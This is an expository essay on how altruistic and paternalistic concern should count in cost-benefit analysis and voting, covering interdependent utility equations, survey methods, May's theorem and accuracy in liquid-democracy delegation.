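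These distinctions affect the value of a statistical life, which governments use to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. Brady (2008), in *The Value of Human Life*, gives the example of a study whose participants would each pay about $1,589 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 2,000. Two thousand such people would together pay about $3.18 million to prevent, on average, one death among them. That total is the value of a statistical life, although nobody has been asked to price a particular person's life.

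Most such estimates measure what people would pay for their own safety. Brady argues that this omits safety-focused altruism and leads agencies to reject worthwhile regulations. He cites Jones-Lee's suggestion that including it would raise the value of a statistical life by 10 to 40 per cent. This would have raised the US Environmental Protection Agency's figure at the time from up to $6.1 million to about $6.7 million to $8.5 million. Brady reworked two of the agency's analyses and found that the adjustment could change which programmes appeared worth their cost. The adjustment is still far smaller than the fivefold difference that Viscusi and colleagues found in Greensboro.

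The cost-benefit test counts the wishes of someone who wants Gus to be safe whatever he thinks, and ignores those of someone who respects what he wants. This may seem perverse, and it would be hard to defend if the test were meant to give each person a say, but it is meant only to find out whether everyone could gain. Respectful concern adds nothing because Gus's own willingness to pay, less what he pays, already measures how well he does by his own lights. The test counts a paternalist's wishes because this figure doesn't measure what the paternalist wants.

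But counting paternalistic concern can threaten individual sovereignty, as in the case of the cyclists. Suppose wearing a helmet would bother Gus as much as losing £10, and Fay would pay £15 to see him in one. Making the helmet compulsory passes the cost-benefit test, because she could pay him £12 to wear it and both would gain. If she does pay him, he has consented, but the government overrules him if it imposes the helmet without compensation. Public spending on suicide prevention raises a more serious form of the problem because, as *Is prevention of suicide worth less?* observes, people who would pay for it want to stop someone else from taking a certain action.

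### Asking about altruism

A survey question may leave unclear who else will pay. Bergstrom describes a typical question asking the most a household would pay for a programme to increase the whooping crane population by ten per cent. Some people may think the increase depends on their contribution alone, while others may think everyone like them will pay higher taxes. He expects people with strong altruistic motives to give a much larger answer under the first reading, but he thinks analysts need the answer under the second. Another study went back to people who had put a value on wildlife and asked for their reasons. About 40 per cent said they wanted to do their fair share, which is not the same as stating what the animals are worth to them.

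The economist Per-Olov Johansson proposed telling respondents that everyone else will pay exactly what the project is worth to them. A non-paternalistic altruist would then state only their private value, while someone concerned about others' safety would still add the value they place on it.

Many surveys instead ask people whether they would accept a specific charge, which they assume everyone will pay. If Gus values the barrier at £30, Fay will accept a charge of up to £50 each. At £50, she gains £10 and he loses £20, and his loss matters as much to her as her own gain. Her answer understates her private value of £60 because she doesn't want Gus to pay much more than the barrier is worth to him. If he valued it at £90, she would accept up to £70 each, and her answer would overstate her private value.

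Johansson and Kriström calculate the size of such errors in an example with two people who each have a disposable income of 20,000. The altruistic person's private value for an environmental improvement is about 198. She would accept an equal charge of up to 264 if the other person values the improvement more than she does, but only up to 159 if the other values it less. They see no easy remedy. Asking people to name their own maximum, with Johansson's instruction about what others will pay, would avoid this error in theory, but it gives people a reason to exaggerate or understate their maximum to influence the decision.

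### What kind of concern people have

Whether analysts should add concern for others depends on what people care about, and experiments have given mixed answers. *Is Altruism Paternalistic?* (Jacobsson, Johannesson and Borgquist 2007) reports experiments in which people could donate money or nicotine patches to a smoker with diabetes. The patient was willing to pay something for patches but less than their market price, so by his own preferences he would have been better off with the cash. People who could give only patches donated 40 per cent more than people who could give only money. When donors could give both, more than 90 per cent of donations were in patches. The results were similar in three further experiments, which varied the framing, replaced the money with food stamps or replaced the patches with exercise. The donors cared more about the patient's health than about what he wanted,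 so on Jones-Lee's account much of their concern would be included in the sum.

Messer and colleagues found the opposite in laboratory experiments with real money. Each member of a group knew what everyone would receive if a programme went ahead and stated the highest charge they would accept. The experimenters then drew a cost at random. If a majority had accepted at least that amount, the programme went ahead and everyone paid that cost. When payoffs were equal, people stated roughly what the programme was worth to them. When payoffs were unequal, people who would gain most understated its value to them and people who would gain least overstated it, as they would if they cared about how well the others did overall.

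Money alone cannot reveal whether people care especially about others' safety, so Messer and colleagues ran a second experiment on insurance against a financial loss. When everyone faces the same risk, someone who wants others to be insured, regardless of what those others must pay, should pay more for a group policy than for a personal one, while someone who cares about others' overall welfare should pay the same for both. The researchers found no evidence that people would pay more for the group policy. This is compatible with the nicotine-patch results if people are more paternalistic about health than about money. The researchers also warned against concluding that paternalistic altruism does not exist.

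Gyrd-Hansen, Kjær and Nielsen (2016), in *The value of mortality risk reductions*, studied the question in the context of road safety in Denmark, where 240 people a year, or about 4 in 100,000, were dying in traffic. In an online survey, respondents chose ten times between two safety initiatives and no initiative. The initiatives would prevent 60, 120 or 180 deaths a year and raise taxes by different amounts. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that everyone else would pay exactly what the initiative was worth to them. This group was willing to pay more than a group that expected an ordinary tax. A third group, asked to predict the average citizen's choices, thought other people valued safety less than respondents themselves did.

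The Danish respondents seem to have reduced their answers to avoid making others pay too much, as Fay did when she stopped at £50. But they can't all be right that other people value safety less than they do. Their concern was non-paternalistic, but it depended on mistaken beliefs about what others wanted, so the survey would have understated the value of safety. Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues also list several earlier studies in which people offered less for public road safety than for a device that would protect only them. Although studies of health programmes have found the reverse, the road safety results mean that analysts cannot assume altruism always inflates survey answers.

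People may also defer more readily to those who resemble them. In an experiment in *Far from free* (Brütt and Ernst, 2025), 600 Americans could restrict another person's choice between smaller payments now and larger payments later. Each participant decided for two people, one among the most similar to them on traits such as religion, age and politics, and one among the least similar. Participants restricted both at about the same rate, but the restrictions more closely matched their beliefs about the other person's wishes when that person was similar, and their own preferences when the person was dissimilar. A single survey respondent may therefore have non-paternalistic concern for some beneficiaries of a project and paternalistic concern for others.

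Few people seem paternalistic enough to want to take away others' choices. *VoxEu Column on Paternalistic Preferences* (Urban, 2025) describes an experiment in which 14,000 Americans strongly supported giving people information to help them decide but resisted removing their freedom to choose. In *Paternalism Across the World*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues found the same general preference among about 60,000 people in 58 countries, with wide variation between and within countries. These experiments measured support for intervention rather than willingness to pay, and someone who objects to compulsory helmets may still be willing to pay to make other people safer.

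Recent surveys still report large altruistic values without separating the two kinds of concern. In *Quantifying the Altruism Value for a Rare Pediatric Disease*, Shafrin, Thahir and colleagues (2025) asked 215 American adults who did not intend to have children, or more children, about a new treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a severe genetic disease. On average they would pay $799 a year in extra taxes for other people's children to have the treatment. The researchers reduced this to $80 because people tend to overestimate small probabilities, and about 1 in 10,000 babies have the disease. Sarepta Therapeutics, which develops treatments for the disease, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

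Even the $80 exceeds the $45 a year that a conventional calculation gives as the treatment's value per person. Adding the two is correct if respondents care specifically about children's health. If they care about the families' overall welfare, taxes included, some or all of the $80 is the double counting that Milgrom and Bergstrom warned about. To tell which they care about, analysts would need a survey that measures concern for health and concern for wealth separately, as *Altruism by age and social proximity* set out to do.

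Another difficulty is that people may offer less per life as the number of lives at risk grows. In *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk* (2026), 25 people in Britain said how much of a hypothetical £100,000 they would spend to save lives. For people in their own country, they offered an average of £13,175 to save one person, £2,972 per person to save five and £721 per person to save thirty-two. For groups of more than 10,000, they offered about £7 per life. An analyst who measured concern for one stranger and multiplied it by the population would therefore greatly overstate the total. The study was small and nobody paid real money, but the decline was already steep for small groups, where few participants had reached the spending limit.

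### Guidance for analysts

Johansson and Kriström found that two of the main guides to surveys of this kind do not address how to handle altruism. One is a 1993 report on contingent valuation by a panel that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration convened after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, and the other is a widely cited professional guide from 2017. Both touch on warm glow, the satisfaction people get from the act of giving, but Bishop (2018) reports that economists still dispute whether values that come from warm glow belong in economic values at all. By Ng's reasoning, the satisfaction itself would count, since it is part of the giver's own happiness.

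In practice, agencies have mostly left altruism out. Brady found in 2008 that US agencies valued public safety programmes using estimates of what people would pay to reduce risks to themselves, and *Altruism by age and social proximity* notes that such analyses typically ignore altruism. Leaving altruism out avoids double counting, but also excludes concern specifically for others' safety, which Jones-Lee's argument would include.

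Johansson and Kriström suggest a way to separate the two. Researchers would ask one group of respondents whether they would pay a given sum for their own benefit alone, and another group whether they would pay a given sum for all their reasons together. They would also ask about motives to identify people whose concern for others is non-paternalistic. For those people they would use the private values from the first group, and for everyone else the total values from the second. The method relies on people knowing and reporting why they care about others, and Dworkin doubted that surveys could establish this.

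## When people's preferences depend on one another

In the cost-benefit examples, Fay cared about Gus, but Gus cared only about himself, so an analyst could work out Gus's utility first and then Fay's. Ann's concern for Ben was one-sided too. If two people care about each other's overall satisfaction, each person's utility depends on the other's, so the analyst has no obvious place to start.

Suppose Ann and Ben each care about the other's full utility with a coefficient of 0.5. Write *p* for a person's self-regarding utility, or personal part, and *U* for their full utility:

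*U*(Ann) = *p*(Ann) + 0.5 × *U*(Ben),

*U*(Ben) = *p*(Ben) + 0.5 × *U*(Ann).

The park is worth 10 to Ben and nothing to Ann personally. His 10 is worth 5 to her, her 5 is worth another 2.5 to him, and his 2.5 is worth another 1.25 to her. The additions keep shrinking, and the totals settle at 13.33 for Ben and 6.67 for Ann. The library is worth 3 to Ann personally and nothing to Ben, and the same process brings its value to 4 for her and 2 for him. Cara's 12 raises the library's total to 18, so the park wins by 20 to 18. If Ann and Ben had cared only about each other's personal parts, the additions would have stopped after one round, and the library would have won by 16.5 to 15.

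For any number of people, the equations take the form

*U* = *p* + *AU*.

Here *U* and *p* are lists with one entry per person, and each row of the table *A* records how much one person cares about each of the others' full utilities. Moving *AU* to the left gives (*I* − *A*)*U* = *p*, where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. If *I* − *A* has an inverse, the solution is

*U* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*p*.

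When the rounds of concern shrink toward zero, this equals *p* + *Ap* + *A*²*p* + …. The first term is what people gain for themselves, the second is other people's concern for those gains, the third is concern for that concern, and so on.

### Echoes and scales

The extra rounds changed the town's decision without changing what Ann or Ben wants. If Ann's coefficient on Ben is *a* and his on her is *b*, the solution for Ann is

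*U*(Ann) = [*p*(Ann) + *a* × *p*(Ben)] / (1 − *ab*).

The denominator is the same for every option, so she ranks the options as she would if she cared only about Ben's personal part. The echoes only multiply her utilities and Ben's by 4/3 and leave Cara's unchanged.

If the numbers measure happiness, and Ben is in fact happier because Ann is happy for him, the extra happiness belongs in the total. If the numbers represent how much say each person has, Ann and Ben have gained a third more influence while wanting the same things as before. The increase is not further evidence about which plan is better, because nobody has learned anything new.

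*Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* (Simon, Saari and Keller, 2020) removes the multiplication by requiring each person's weights to add up to 1, as under the fixed-share rule, while letting people place them on others' full utilities. If Ann and Ben each put half their weight on their own personal part and half on the other's full utility, solving the equations gives each of them a weight of two thirds on their own personal part and one third on the other's. Everyone's effective weight is then 1, and the library wins by 15 to 10.

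In *Altruistic Utility Functions for Joint Decisions*, Bell and Keeney (2009) thought that a model of altruism should include only the personal part of other people's utility. When a couple share a meal, her enjoyment pleases him, his pleasure pleases her, and so on forever, which they regarded as double counting. Simon and colleagues replied that solving both equations together avoids the endless calculation. This deals with the mathematical difficulty, but Ben's 13.33 still includes his pleasure at Ann's pleasure at his park. That doesn't change either person's ranking, so it is harmless when Ann or Ben is working out what to choose, but it matters when a third party adds their utilities to Cara's.

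The equations also need more information than a ranking provides. Dziewulski and Woźny (2026), in *On pure altruism*, give an example of a parent who would gain 1 from an option that their child would rather avoid. A parent who adds the two utilities takes the option if the child's loss is 0.5 but refuses it if the loss is 2. Both numbers represent the same ranking by the child, so "I add my child's utility to mine" does not define a preference until someone fixes the scale.

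Dziewulski and Woźny instead describe a parent by a rule that turns any ranking the child might have into a ranking for the parent. The parent has core preferences, which settle any choice that makes no difference to the child. One parent is more altruistic than another if the child would prefer the first parent's choices, whatever the child wants. A parent is altruistic in an absolute sense if they are more altruistic than someone who has the same core preferences and always follows them. They prove that absolute altruism is equivalent to a Pareto principle within the family: whenever the parent's core preferences agree with the child's, the parent follows them.

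This definition does not require comparing how strongly the two people feel, but it also does not determine how a parent should settle a conflict with the child, or how much weight society should give either of them. It does not cover a child who responds to the parent's preferences, a case Dziewulski and Woźny leave for future work. Mutual concern still requires the equations and a common scale.

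### When the rounds die away

Sometimes the equations have a solution that makes no sense. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, discuss an example from the economists David Pearce and Ted Bergstrom in which two people each place a coefficient of 2 on the other's utility. The only solution is

*U*₁ = −(*p*₁ + 2*p*₂)/3,

and the same with the subscripts swapped. Each person wants good things for both of them, yet the formula makes both worse off whenever either gains. The rounds explain why. A gain of 1 to the first person is worth 2 to the second, which is worth 4 to the first, then 8 to the second, and the series never settles. The algebra produces an answer, but it is not the sum of the rounds. *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* poses a puzzle about Romeo and Juliet, who love spaghetti and each other. With coefficients of 2, the formula would make both of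 them happiest with no spaghetti at all.

For two people who wish each other well, the amounts they receive in successive rounds approach zero when *ab* is less than 1. In a larger group, the amounts approach zero if each person's coefficients on the others add up to less than 1, a condition that Abram Demski suggests in *Comparing Utilities* (2020), an essay on combining people's preferences. For example, if nobody's coefficients total more than 0.8, the largest amount anyone receives in one round is at most 0.8 times the largest amount in the round before.

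A total above 1 doesn't always cause trouble, though. The mother who cared twice as much about her son's music lessons as about her own classes has a coefficient of 2. If he puts a coefficient of 0.4 on her utility, the product is 0.8, so the rounds still shrink.

Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, used the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices to study when interdependent utilities determine a unique utility for each person from what everyone consumes. In *I* − *A*, each person's row has a 1 on the diagonal and the negatives of that person's coefficients elsewhere. The matrix has a dominant diagonal if, after a change of units if necessary, the 1 in every row is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries.

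Bergstrom extended the theory to infinitely many people to cover an endless line of generations. In a simple case, each generation gives the next generation's full utility a weight of 0.5. The first generation then gives its grandchildren a weight of 0.25 and its great-grandchildren 0.125, although its equation doesn't include them directly. If society adds up the full utilities, the first generation has an effective weight of 1, the second 1.5 and the third 1.75, and later weights approach 2. Later generations count for more because more ancestors care about them.

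Utilities that are not simple sums can have several solutions. In an example that Ray and Vohra borrow, each of two people has a utility equal to the square root of the other's. Both utilities could be 0 or both could be 1, so two people who love each other might both be happy or both be unhappy in the same circumstances.

Mutual concern doesn't create the conflict in Sen's paradox if the utilities are well behaved. Ray and Vohra consider people who each choose an action and are affected by others' actions only through those others' utilities. They prove that if nobody can gain by changing their own action, no other combination of actions would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. The proof requires the utilities to be continuous and to have a single, stable solution for the whole group and for every part of it.

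The theorem holds for people who like each other because Ben can improve only his own personal part, and whatever improves it also pleases everyone who cares about him. Surprisingly, it also covers people who hate each other. It doesn't cover Prude, who cares about what Lewd reads rather than how well Lewd's life goes, or the single site in the park example, where one person's gain directly prevents another's.

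### People who care only about each other

Demski describes two lovers, Avery and Briar, who have no personal preferences and place a coefficient of 1 on each other's utility. Their equations are

*U*(Avery) = *U*(Briar),

*U*(Briar) = *U*(Avery).

Any utility satisfies the equations, as long as both lovers have the same one. The park could be worth 5 to each and the library 100, or the other way round, so the equations don't determine which project they prefer. The matrix *I* − *A* has no inverse because each row is the negative of the other. If Avery had a personal gain of 1, the equations would have no solution, since Avery's utility would have to be both equal to Briar's and 1 higher.

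The same thing happens in any closed group where everyone defers. Three friends choosing a restaurant may each want only what the other two want on average. Any utility for a restaurant then satisfies the equations, as long as all three friends have the same one. Deferring to the group instead of to one another doesn't help. Simon and colleagues model people who care about the success of a group, which depends partly on its members' satisfaction. Their method fails if, for example, ten members want only what the group wants and the group's utility is just the average of theirs. At least one person must want something for a reason other than someone else wanting it. Eve, who wants only what Ben wants, causes no difficulty because Ben wants a park.

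Simon and colleagues observe that a tiny change in people's preferences is enough to restore a solution, but the solution then depends heavily on which change is made. Suppose Briar puts 1 per cent of the weight on a personal liking for the park and 99 per cent on Avery's utility, while Avery still puts everything on Briar's. The only solution gives both lovers a full utility equal to Briar's liking for the park. If instead Avery keeps 1 per cent for a personal liking for the library and Briar keeps 3 per cent for the park, each lover's full utility places about three quarters of its weight on Briar's liking and one quarter on Avery's. Swapping the 1 and the 3 would put about three quarters on Avery's liking instead. A survey could hardly measure such small differences reliably.

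A more natural reading is that the lovers are indifferent. Neither has a personal gain to start the first round, so the gains in every later round are also zero. Dziewulski and Woźny's framework suggests the same answer. They call a parent who adopts the child's ranking a conformist, and show that nobody is more altruistic. A conformist is indifferent between all the options when the child is, so the conformist's core preferences are complete indifference. Two conformists who both happened to favour the park would have no reason to change their minds, though neither would have had a reason to favour it initially.

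A town that wants to give everyone a say can reasonably treat Avery and Briar as having abstained. But if it wants to measure welfare, it should not assume they have nothing at stake, since a noisy building might keep both lovers awake.

### The most caring sibling

Even when the equations have a sensible solution, they can put caring people at a disadvantage. Demski illustrates this with five siblings, Primus, Secundus, Tertius, Quartus and Quintus. Primus places a coefficient of 0.2 on each other sibling's utility, while the other four use 0.1. Nobody's coefficients total more than 0.8, so the effects shrink toward zero over successive rounds. The table shows how much a gain of 1 adds to the sum of all five utilities, depending on who receives it.

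| | Gain to Primus | Gain to Secundus |
|---|---|---|
| The gain itself | 1 | 1 |
| Others' concern for the gain | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Concern for that concern | 0.2 | 0.23 |
| All later rounds | 0.174 | 0.205 |
| Total | 1.774 | 1.935 |

When Primus gains, four siblings are pleased by 0.1 each, whereas when Secundus gains, Primus is pleased by 0.2 and the other three by 0.1 each. Later rounds widen the gap. The totals over all rounds are the siblings' effective weights, and Tertius, Quartus and Quintus have the same weight as Secundus. If Primus had cared as little as the others, everyone's weight would have been 1.667. Primus's extra concern raised all five weights but raised Primus's the least, so the personal interests of Primus, who cares the most, now count for less than anyone else's.

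The bias also affects what each sibling wants. Secundus starts with equal concern for Primus and Tertius. Once all the rounds are included, Secundus values a personal gain to Tertius at 0.176 and an equal gain to Primus at 0.161, because Tertius's gain pleases the rest of the family more.

Demski calls a perfectly selfish person the "utility monster" of such a family, meaning someone with outsized influence on the group's decisions. The altruists keep helping this person and get nothing back. But the advantage is limited when the altruists also care about one another. Suppose Quintus cares about nobody, and the other four place a coefficient *c* on every sibling, including Quintus. Quintus's weight is then 1 + *c* times anyone else's, so a coefficient of 0.1 gives an advantage of 10 per cent. The advantage must stay below a third, because the rounds among the other four would no longer shrink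 if *c* were 1/3. If the four cared only about Quintus, his weight would be 1 + 4*c* times anyone else's, with no upper limit.

Demski proposes that people care only about the personal parts of other people's preferences. Secundus would then care equally about Primus and Tertius, with a coefficient of 0.1 on each, and Primus's generosity would not affect what Secundus wants. This is equivalent to stopping after the second row of the table. It corrects the bias in what each sibling wants, but the sum still gives Primus a weight of 1.4 and the others 1.5 each, because Primus's extra concern goes to everyone except Primus.

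The fixed-share rule would be much worse for Primus, who would give away 0.8, keep 0.2 and receive 0.4. Primus would end up with a total weight of 0.6, while each of the others would have 1.1. The weights become equal if society ignores everyone's concern for others, but then Primus's generosity has no effect on the decision.

A commenter on the essay objected that caring about someone's preferences includes caring about the people they care about, which the remedy leaves out. If Ben cares most about his daughter, Ann can hardly give him what he wants while ignoring how his daughter is doing. Demski agreed, but did not know how to balance this against fairness to Primus.

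### Whether Primus has a complaint

The same commenter doubted there was any unfairness to correct. Primus gets some satisfaction from seeing the others do well, so a group that wants to satisfy everyone as much as possible should give less weight to Primus's personal interests.

This is a good argument if the numbers measure happiness. In the first round, a gain to Secundus pleases Primus twice as much as an equal gain to Primus pleases Secundus, so giving the gain to Secundus produces more total happiness. On this view, Primus is in the same position as Dworkin's theatregoers, who lost because fewer people wanted them to win.

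Primus may still prefer a different result. Suppose the family can buy a present worth 1.05 to Primus or one worth 1 to Secundus. With the weights in the table, Primus's present scores 1.86 and Secundus's scores 1.94, so the family buys Secundus's. But by Primus's full utility, which includes concern for Secundus, the first present is worth 1.19 and the second only 0.32. The family overrules Primus because Primus is generous. If Primus had claimed to care no more than the others do, the weights would have been equal and the family would have bought Primus's present.

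Secundus still wins under Demski's remedy, by 1.5 to 1.47, so Primus has a reason to hide some of this concern under either version. The commenter accepted that such incentives can be harmful, but thought people should deal with them when deciding how to act, rather than by changing the account of what people value.

If the aim is to give each person a say, Primus's position looks different again. With concern for personal parts only, Primus's coefficients add up to 1.8 and everyone else's to 1.4. Primus has the most influence over the total but the least weight within it, because the extra 0.4 all goes to the others. Someone who thinks people may give their weight away will accept this. The example of the presents shows why Primus might still object: Primus meant to help the others, not to lose close decisions to them.

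Demski thinks of utilitarianism as a coalition that people join for mutual benefit, and wants it to reward them for becoming less selfish. If two founders average their utility functions, and the coalition then averages the result with a newcomer's, the newcomer has a weight of one half and each founder has a quarter, so members benefit from joining late. The coalition could instead take a fresh average of all three people's utility functions. This is fair if all three start out selfish, but it penalizes a newcomer who already cares about the founders. If she gives each founder a quarter of her concern, the fresh average gives her personal interests a weight of 1/6 and each founder's 5/12, whereas hers would have had 1/3 if she had stayed selfish.

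The commenter thought this was the correct outcome, because someone who cares about the coalition's members gets part of what she wants whenever the coalition helps them. It makes sense to reward people who adopt caring about others as a strategy, but not people who simply care. The commenter also proposed that a coalition should count what its members would want on reflection, including how they would choose to change their own values. These preferences should be mostly the same no matter when a person joins, so joining late would bring little advantage.

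This reply requires the coalition to distinguish strategic concern from sincere concern. An observer would find that difficult, and Demski doubts that the two are fully separate even within one person. He suggests that human values partly result from a long evolutionary bargain, in which a readiness to care about others had to survive attempts to exploit it.

He also describes a strategy for individuals, which is to care about other people slightly more than they care about you. A selfish sibling would then receive almost no concern, and the others would match Primus's 0.2. But two people who follow this strategy will keep raising their concern until each cares about the other as much as about themselves. If each cares about the other's full utility, both coefficients are then 1, and the equations break down as they did for Avery and Briar. If each cares only about the personal part of the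 other's utility, they both give the two people's interests equal weight.

How much these incentives matter depends on why someone accepts a rule that adds up preferences. The commenter distinguished people who think everyone could agree to such a rule from people who think satisfying preferences is good in itself. For the first group, Primus's lost present is a serious defect, because an agreement has to attract members and discourage them from pretending to be selfish. The second group has to decide instead what makes satisfying preferences valuable, and whether Primus's pleasure in Secundus's present is part of that.

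## Deferring votes and deferring judgments

Groups often decide by counting ballots, and a ballot for the park shows only that a person chose it over the library, not how strongly or why. Ann cannot report a gain of 3 from the library and a separate concern of 10 for Ben. She can only vote for one option. If she votes for the park, whether the town should give her vote full weight depends on whether it counts votes to give everyone a say or to find out which plan is better.

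### Equal votes

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions. Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, explains them informally:

- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which preferences.
- Neutrality: neither option gets special treatment.
- Decisiveness: the rule always gives a result, even if only a tie.
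- Positive responsiveness: if the options are tied and one voter moves towards the park while nobody else changes, the park wins.

The proof begins with anonymity, which implies that only the number of votes for each option matters. If the numbers are equal, exchanging the park and the library on every ballot leaves them equal, so a neutral rule must declare a tie. Positive responsiveness implies that one more vote for the park breaks the tie in its favour, and that further votes keep it ahead.

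Suppose Ben backs the park, Cara backs the library and Ann is undecided. The result is a tie. If Ann then backs the park for Ben's sake, positive responsiveness requires the park to win. An official who always ignored Ann would violate anonymity. For example, if Ann and Cara back the library and Ben backs the park, ignoring Ann produces a tie, but if Ann and Ben then exchange ballots, the library wins.

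The official could instead ignore anyone who votes purely to give another person what that person wants. This policy would apply to every voter alike, but a rule based on ballots alone cannot implement it, because ballots do not show motives. May's theorem implies that nobody can discount followers without either singling people out or learning their motives, which is difficult with a secret ballot. The theorem does not prove that discounting followers is wrong, but if the official did learn their motives, Hart's complaint about undercounting would apply, because Ann has no other vote.

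Muñoz points out that unanimity rule and a two-thirds requirement, like majority rule, treat voters equally in the sense of satisfying anonymity, though neither is positively responsive. A town could therefore require a two-thirds majority to stop a popular person's friends from deciding every close vote. But the requirement would equally obstruct people who had reached the same view separately.

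Ben's ballot counts once, but followers can still give him a lot of control. In a town of five, he gets his way every time if Ann and Eve always vote as he wishes. Muñoz mentions an argument that members of a persistent majority have more than equal voting power, because outcomes match their preferences more closely than other people's. He finds the argument intriguing but notes that it relies on a controversial way of measuring power. Ann and Eve can also stop following Ben at any election, so his control lasts only as long as they want it to, but in the meantime Cara and Dan lose every vote.

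### Factions and transferable votes

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued that once citizens form factions, there are only as many votes as factions rather than as many as people. If one faction becomes larger than all the others combined, its particular opinion prevails. He wanted a state to have no factions or, failing that, many factions that are as equal as possible.

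A disciplined faction can give a few people a lot of power. Suppose 51 people in a town of 100 hold a private vote before each election and agree to support whatever wins. Then 26 of them can decide for the whole town. If those 26 have a similar agreement among themselves, 14 are enough.

The people who lose the private vote have to support an option they oppose. Ann doesn't have to do that, because she wants the park for Ben's sake. If the aim is to give people a say, party discipline is more troubling than voluntary deference. But Rousseau saw votes mainly as judgments. He thought citizens should vote on what the common good requires, and a faction replaces many separate judgments with one.

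Liquid democracy makes deferring to other people part of the official procedure. On each issue, people can either vote or delegate their vote to someone else, who may pass it on. *Liquid Democracy with Ranked Delegations* (2021) gives the basic rule that if A delegates to B and B delegates to C, then C casts three votes. The paper traces some of the ideas to an 1884 work by Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll.

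*Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) describes several uses of liquid democracy. The Swedish and German Pirate parties adopted it for some internal decisions, and Google tested it among its staff for three years on minor questions. More recently it has spread to online organizations that run on blockchains, and several of these organizations control billions of dollars. Supporters say that voters can choose a different delegate for each subject, based on who knows most about it, and that people without the time or knowledge to vote can still take part. Some also hope to avoid a semi-permanent class of professional politicians.

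Liquid democracy suits Ann well. She can give Ben her vote without knowing what he wants, and in some versions she can override the delegation by voting directly on any issue she cares about. When she delegates, Ben casts two votes and she casts none, so the total number of votes stays the same, as it does when people divide a fixed share of weight.

Passing votes on can have unexpected results, however. If Ben gives Ann's vote and his own to Dan, whose judgment he trusts, Dan may use both to support the library. Ann deferred to Ben out of affection and may not have wanted that result. Delegations can also form a circle. If Avery and Briar, the lovers who want only what the other wants, delegate to each other, nobody is left to cast either vote. Mooers and colleagues assume that such votes are cast at random, while another team treats them all as votes for the wrong option. Both conventions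 produce a result without reflecting anything the lovers want.

### Followers and accuracy

If votes are evidence, followers may make the group more or less accurate. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about groups that choose between two options by majority vote. If each voter independently has the same better-than-even chance of choosing correctly, the majority is right more often than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes that correlated errors can reduce or reverse the advantage of majority voting.

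Small groups show why.

| Three voters' individual accuracy | How they vote | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60%, 60% | Independently | 64.8% |
| 60%, 60%, 60% | One copies another | 60% |
| 80%, 60%, 60% | Independently | 74.4% |
| 80%, 60%, 60% | One or both of the others copy the best voter | 80% |
| 80%, 60%, 60% | One of the weaker voters copies the other | 60% |

In the first row, the chance that all three are right is 0.6³ = 21.6 per cent, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2 per cent. If one voter copies another, those two always form a majority, so the group is as accurate as the voter who is copied. Copying therefore makes the group less accurate if everyone is equally good, but more accurate if the copied voter is much better than the rest.

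Ideally, each independent voter's weight should be the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of being right. That is about 1.39 for the voter who is right 80 per cent of the time and 0.41 for each of the others. The two weaker voters together have 0.81, so the group should follow the best voter even when they both disagree with that voter. If they were each right more than two thirds of the time, their combined weight would exceed 1.39 and the group should follow them instead. But if one of them copied the other, they should share a single weight.

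The advantage of following the best voter disappears as the group grows. If one voter is right 80 per cent of the time and ten others are each right 60 per cent of the time, an independent majority is right 79.4 per cent of the time. With twelve others, the figure is 80.6 per cent, so the group does better if nobody follows the best voter.

Weights based on accuracy violate anonymity, because exchanging the ballots of a good judge and a poor one can change the result. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) nevertheless argues for weights correlated with competence. It finds that without them, Condorcet's result for large groups is highly unlikely to hold if we do not know in advance how competent the voters are. The proposal gives everyone a weight of at least one, so that no voter loses all influence. This is a compromise between accuracy and giving everyone a say, and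 a town that cares only about equal votes would have no reason to accept it.

### Delegating to experts

Liquid democracy lets voters create unequal weights themselves by delegating their votes to people they think know more. Researchers have studied whether this makes decisions more accurate, usually assuming that voters share a goal and that one option is correct. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (2021) builds on two standard tests. A delegation system does no harm if any loss of accuracy compared with direct voting becomes negligible in large groups. It has positive gain if it makes at least some large groups substantially more accurate.

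Delegation does not automatically pass both tests. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) summarizes the theory as showing that delegation helps only under certain conditions, and that accuracy can fall when a few delegates collect most of the votes. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) reports a model in which, when people have more connections in a network, there are fewer final delegates and the chance of a correct majority falls. A cap on how many votes one person may hold would limit this danger, but would also stop Ann from giving her vote to Ben if he had already reached the cap.

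Caragiannis and Micha described networks in which voters do better by delegating to people who know less than they do. *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy* (2022) replies that their critique has little or no relevance in the real world.

Mooers and colleagues show that the effect of delegation depends heavily on how much of it there is. In their model, everyone knows who the experts are, and each non-expert privately knows how accurate their own information is, which is never more accurate than an expert's. Delegated votes go to the experts at random. For any finite group with at least two non-experts, some pattern of delegation is both stable, meaning nobody would want to change their own choice, and more accurate than having everyone vote. With abstention, such a pattern does not always exist.

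Delegating votes to an expert can make a group slightly more accurate, provided that not too many people delegate. In a group with one expert who is right 70 per cent of the time and four other people whose accuracy lies anywhere between 50 and 70 per cent, the majority is right 71.7 per cent of the time if all five vote. The group does best, at 73.1 per cent, when people delegate only if their own accuracy is below about 54 per cent, which happens in about one case in five. If everyone delegates, the expert decides alone and the group is right 70 per cent of the time.

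The researchers then tested this in an online laboratory experiment with 300 participants. Groups of five or fifteen had to guess which of two boxes held a prize. Each person received a hint and learned the probability that it was correct. Non-experts delegated between two and three and a half times as often as the best strategy required. In a second version, participants could abstain instead of delegating, and they did so about as often as they should have.

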